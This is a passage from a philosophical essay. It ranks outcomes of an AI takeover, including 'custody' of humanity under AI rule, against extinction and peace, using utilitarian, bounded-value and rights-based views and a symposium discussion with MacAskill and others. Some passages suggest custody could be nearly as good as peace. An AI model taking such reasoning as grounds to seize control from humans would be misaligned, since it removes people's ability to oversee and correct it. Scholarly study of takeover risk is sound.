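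By ordinary standards that reason is very strong. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill noted that the US government values a life at around $10 million when it decides how much to spend on safety. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all by a tenth of a percentage point, even without counting future people. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for much smaller decisions applies to one this large. But if it does, it gives as good a reason to make a takeover survivable as to prevent a deadly war.

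This reply works only as long as saving the eight billion doesn't compete with the larger future. Suppose we had to choose between certain excellent custody and a gamble that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of peace and otherwise ends in extinction. On the total view with the cosmic baseline, the gamble is ten times as good.

MacAskill himself raised a similar case, which he called Common-sense Eutopia. In it, a very large population lives extremely well, without war, until the Sun's red giant phase ends in about five billion years, but never leaves the Solar System. Since about 10²² stars are within reach, classical utilitarianism values this at less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. He considered this the theory's most serious problem. The problem also arises when the probabilities aren't tiny. He thought it would be problematic to give up this society for a 10 percent chance of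 one 20 times the size and a 90 percent chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected value.

One way to avoid this result is to give value a ceiling, so that each extra life adds less than the one before. Suppose a future of *N* good lives is worth *N* ÷ (*N* + 10¹⁷), which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Excellent custody, with 10¹⁷ lives, is then worth 0.5, so its loss share is 0.5 even on the cosmic baseline. If the constant in the formula is 10¹⁵ instead, the loss share falls to 0.01.

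It is hard to say where the constant should come from. Tyler John, another participant, thought it would be weird if a particular number of people turned out to be enough. David Manheim suggested this could happen because near-copies of existing lives might add little, so a limited number of varied lives could contain most of the possible value. MacAskill accepted that views on which value diminishes also have serious problems, and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

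The other reply is that the total view ranks outcomes, and morality may include more than bringing about the best one. Most people think a surgeon shouldn't kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though five survivors are better than one. Someone can likewise believe peace is ten trillion times as good as custody and still think it wrong to risk eight billion lives for a slightly better chance of peace.

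This seems the better reply, but it makes the placement less useful. If the rights of living people can override the ranking, a government could agree that custody loses nearly everything and still have a duty to accept it.

### Why extinction is bad in the first place

Some views avoid the conflict because they hold that extinction is bad only because people suffer and die early. On these views, extinction wouldn't be bad at all if everyone freely decided not to have children, so the scale has to run from peace to violent extinction. If we count only deaths, a bloodless takeover scores 0, one that kills half the population scores 0.5, and Parfit's 99 percent war scores 0.99. Turning a 1 percent chance of violent extinction into a 1 percent chance of comfortable custody is then worth the full 0.01, however many stars humanity could otherwise have settled.

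Those figures leave out suffering, which also counts on these views. People under an AI could suffer for much longer than people in a catastrophe that kills everyone in a week. But extinction might bring a special despair, because the dying couldn't comfort each other with the thought that life would go on, and custody would spare people most of that despair.

On other views, extinction involves a further loss beyond the suffering and the deaths, and custody's place on the scale depends on what that loss is. On the total view, it is all the good lives that nobody will live. If it matters that the universe contains beings who can act for moral reasons, ten billion people on Earth are enough, provided the AI leaves them some real choices. If it matters that somebody remembers the dead and preserves their music and jokes, custody could be almost as good as peace. Custody ranks lower if the loss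 is humanity's unfinished projects, such as a complete theory of the universe, which the AI might well finish without us.
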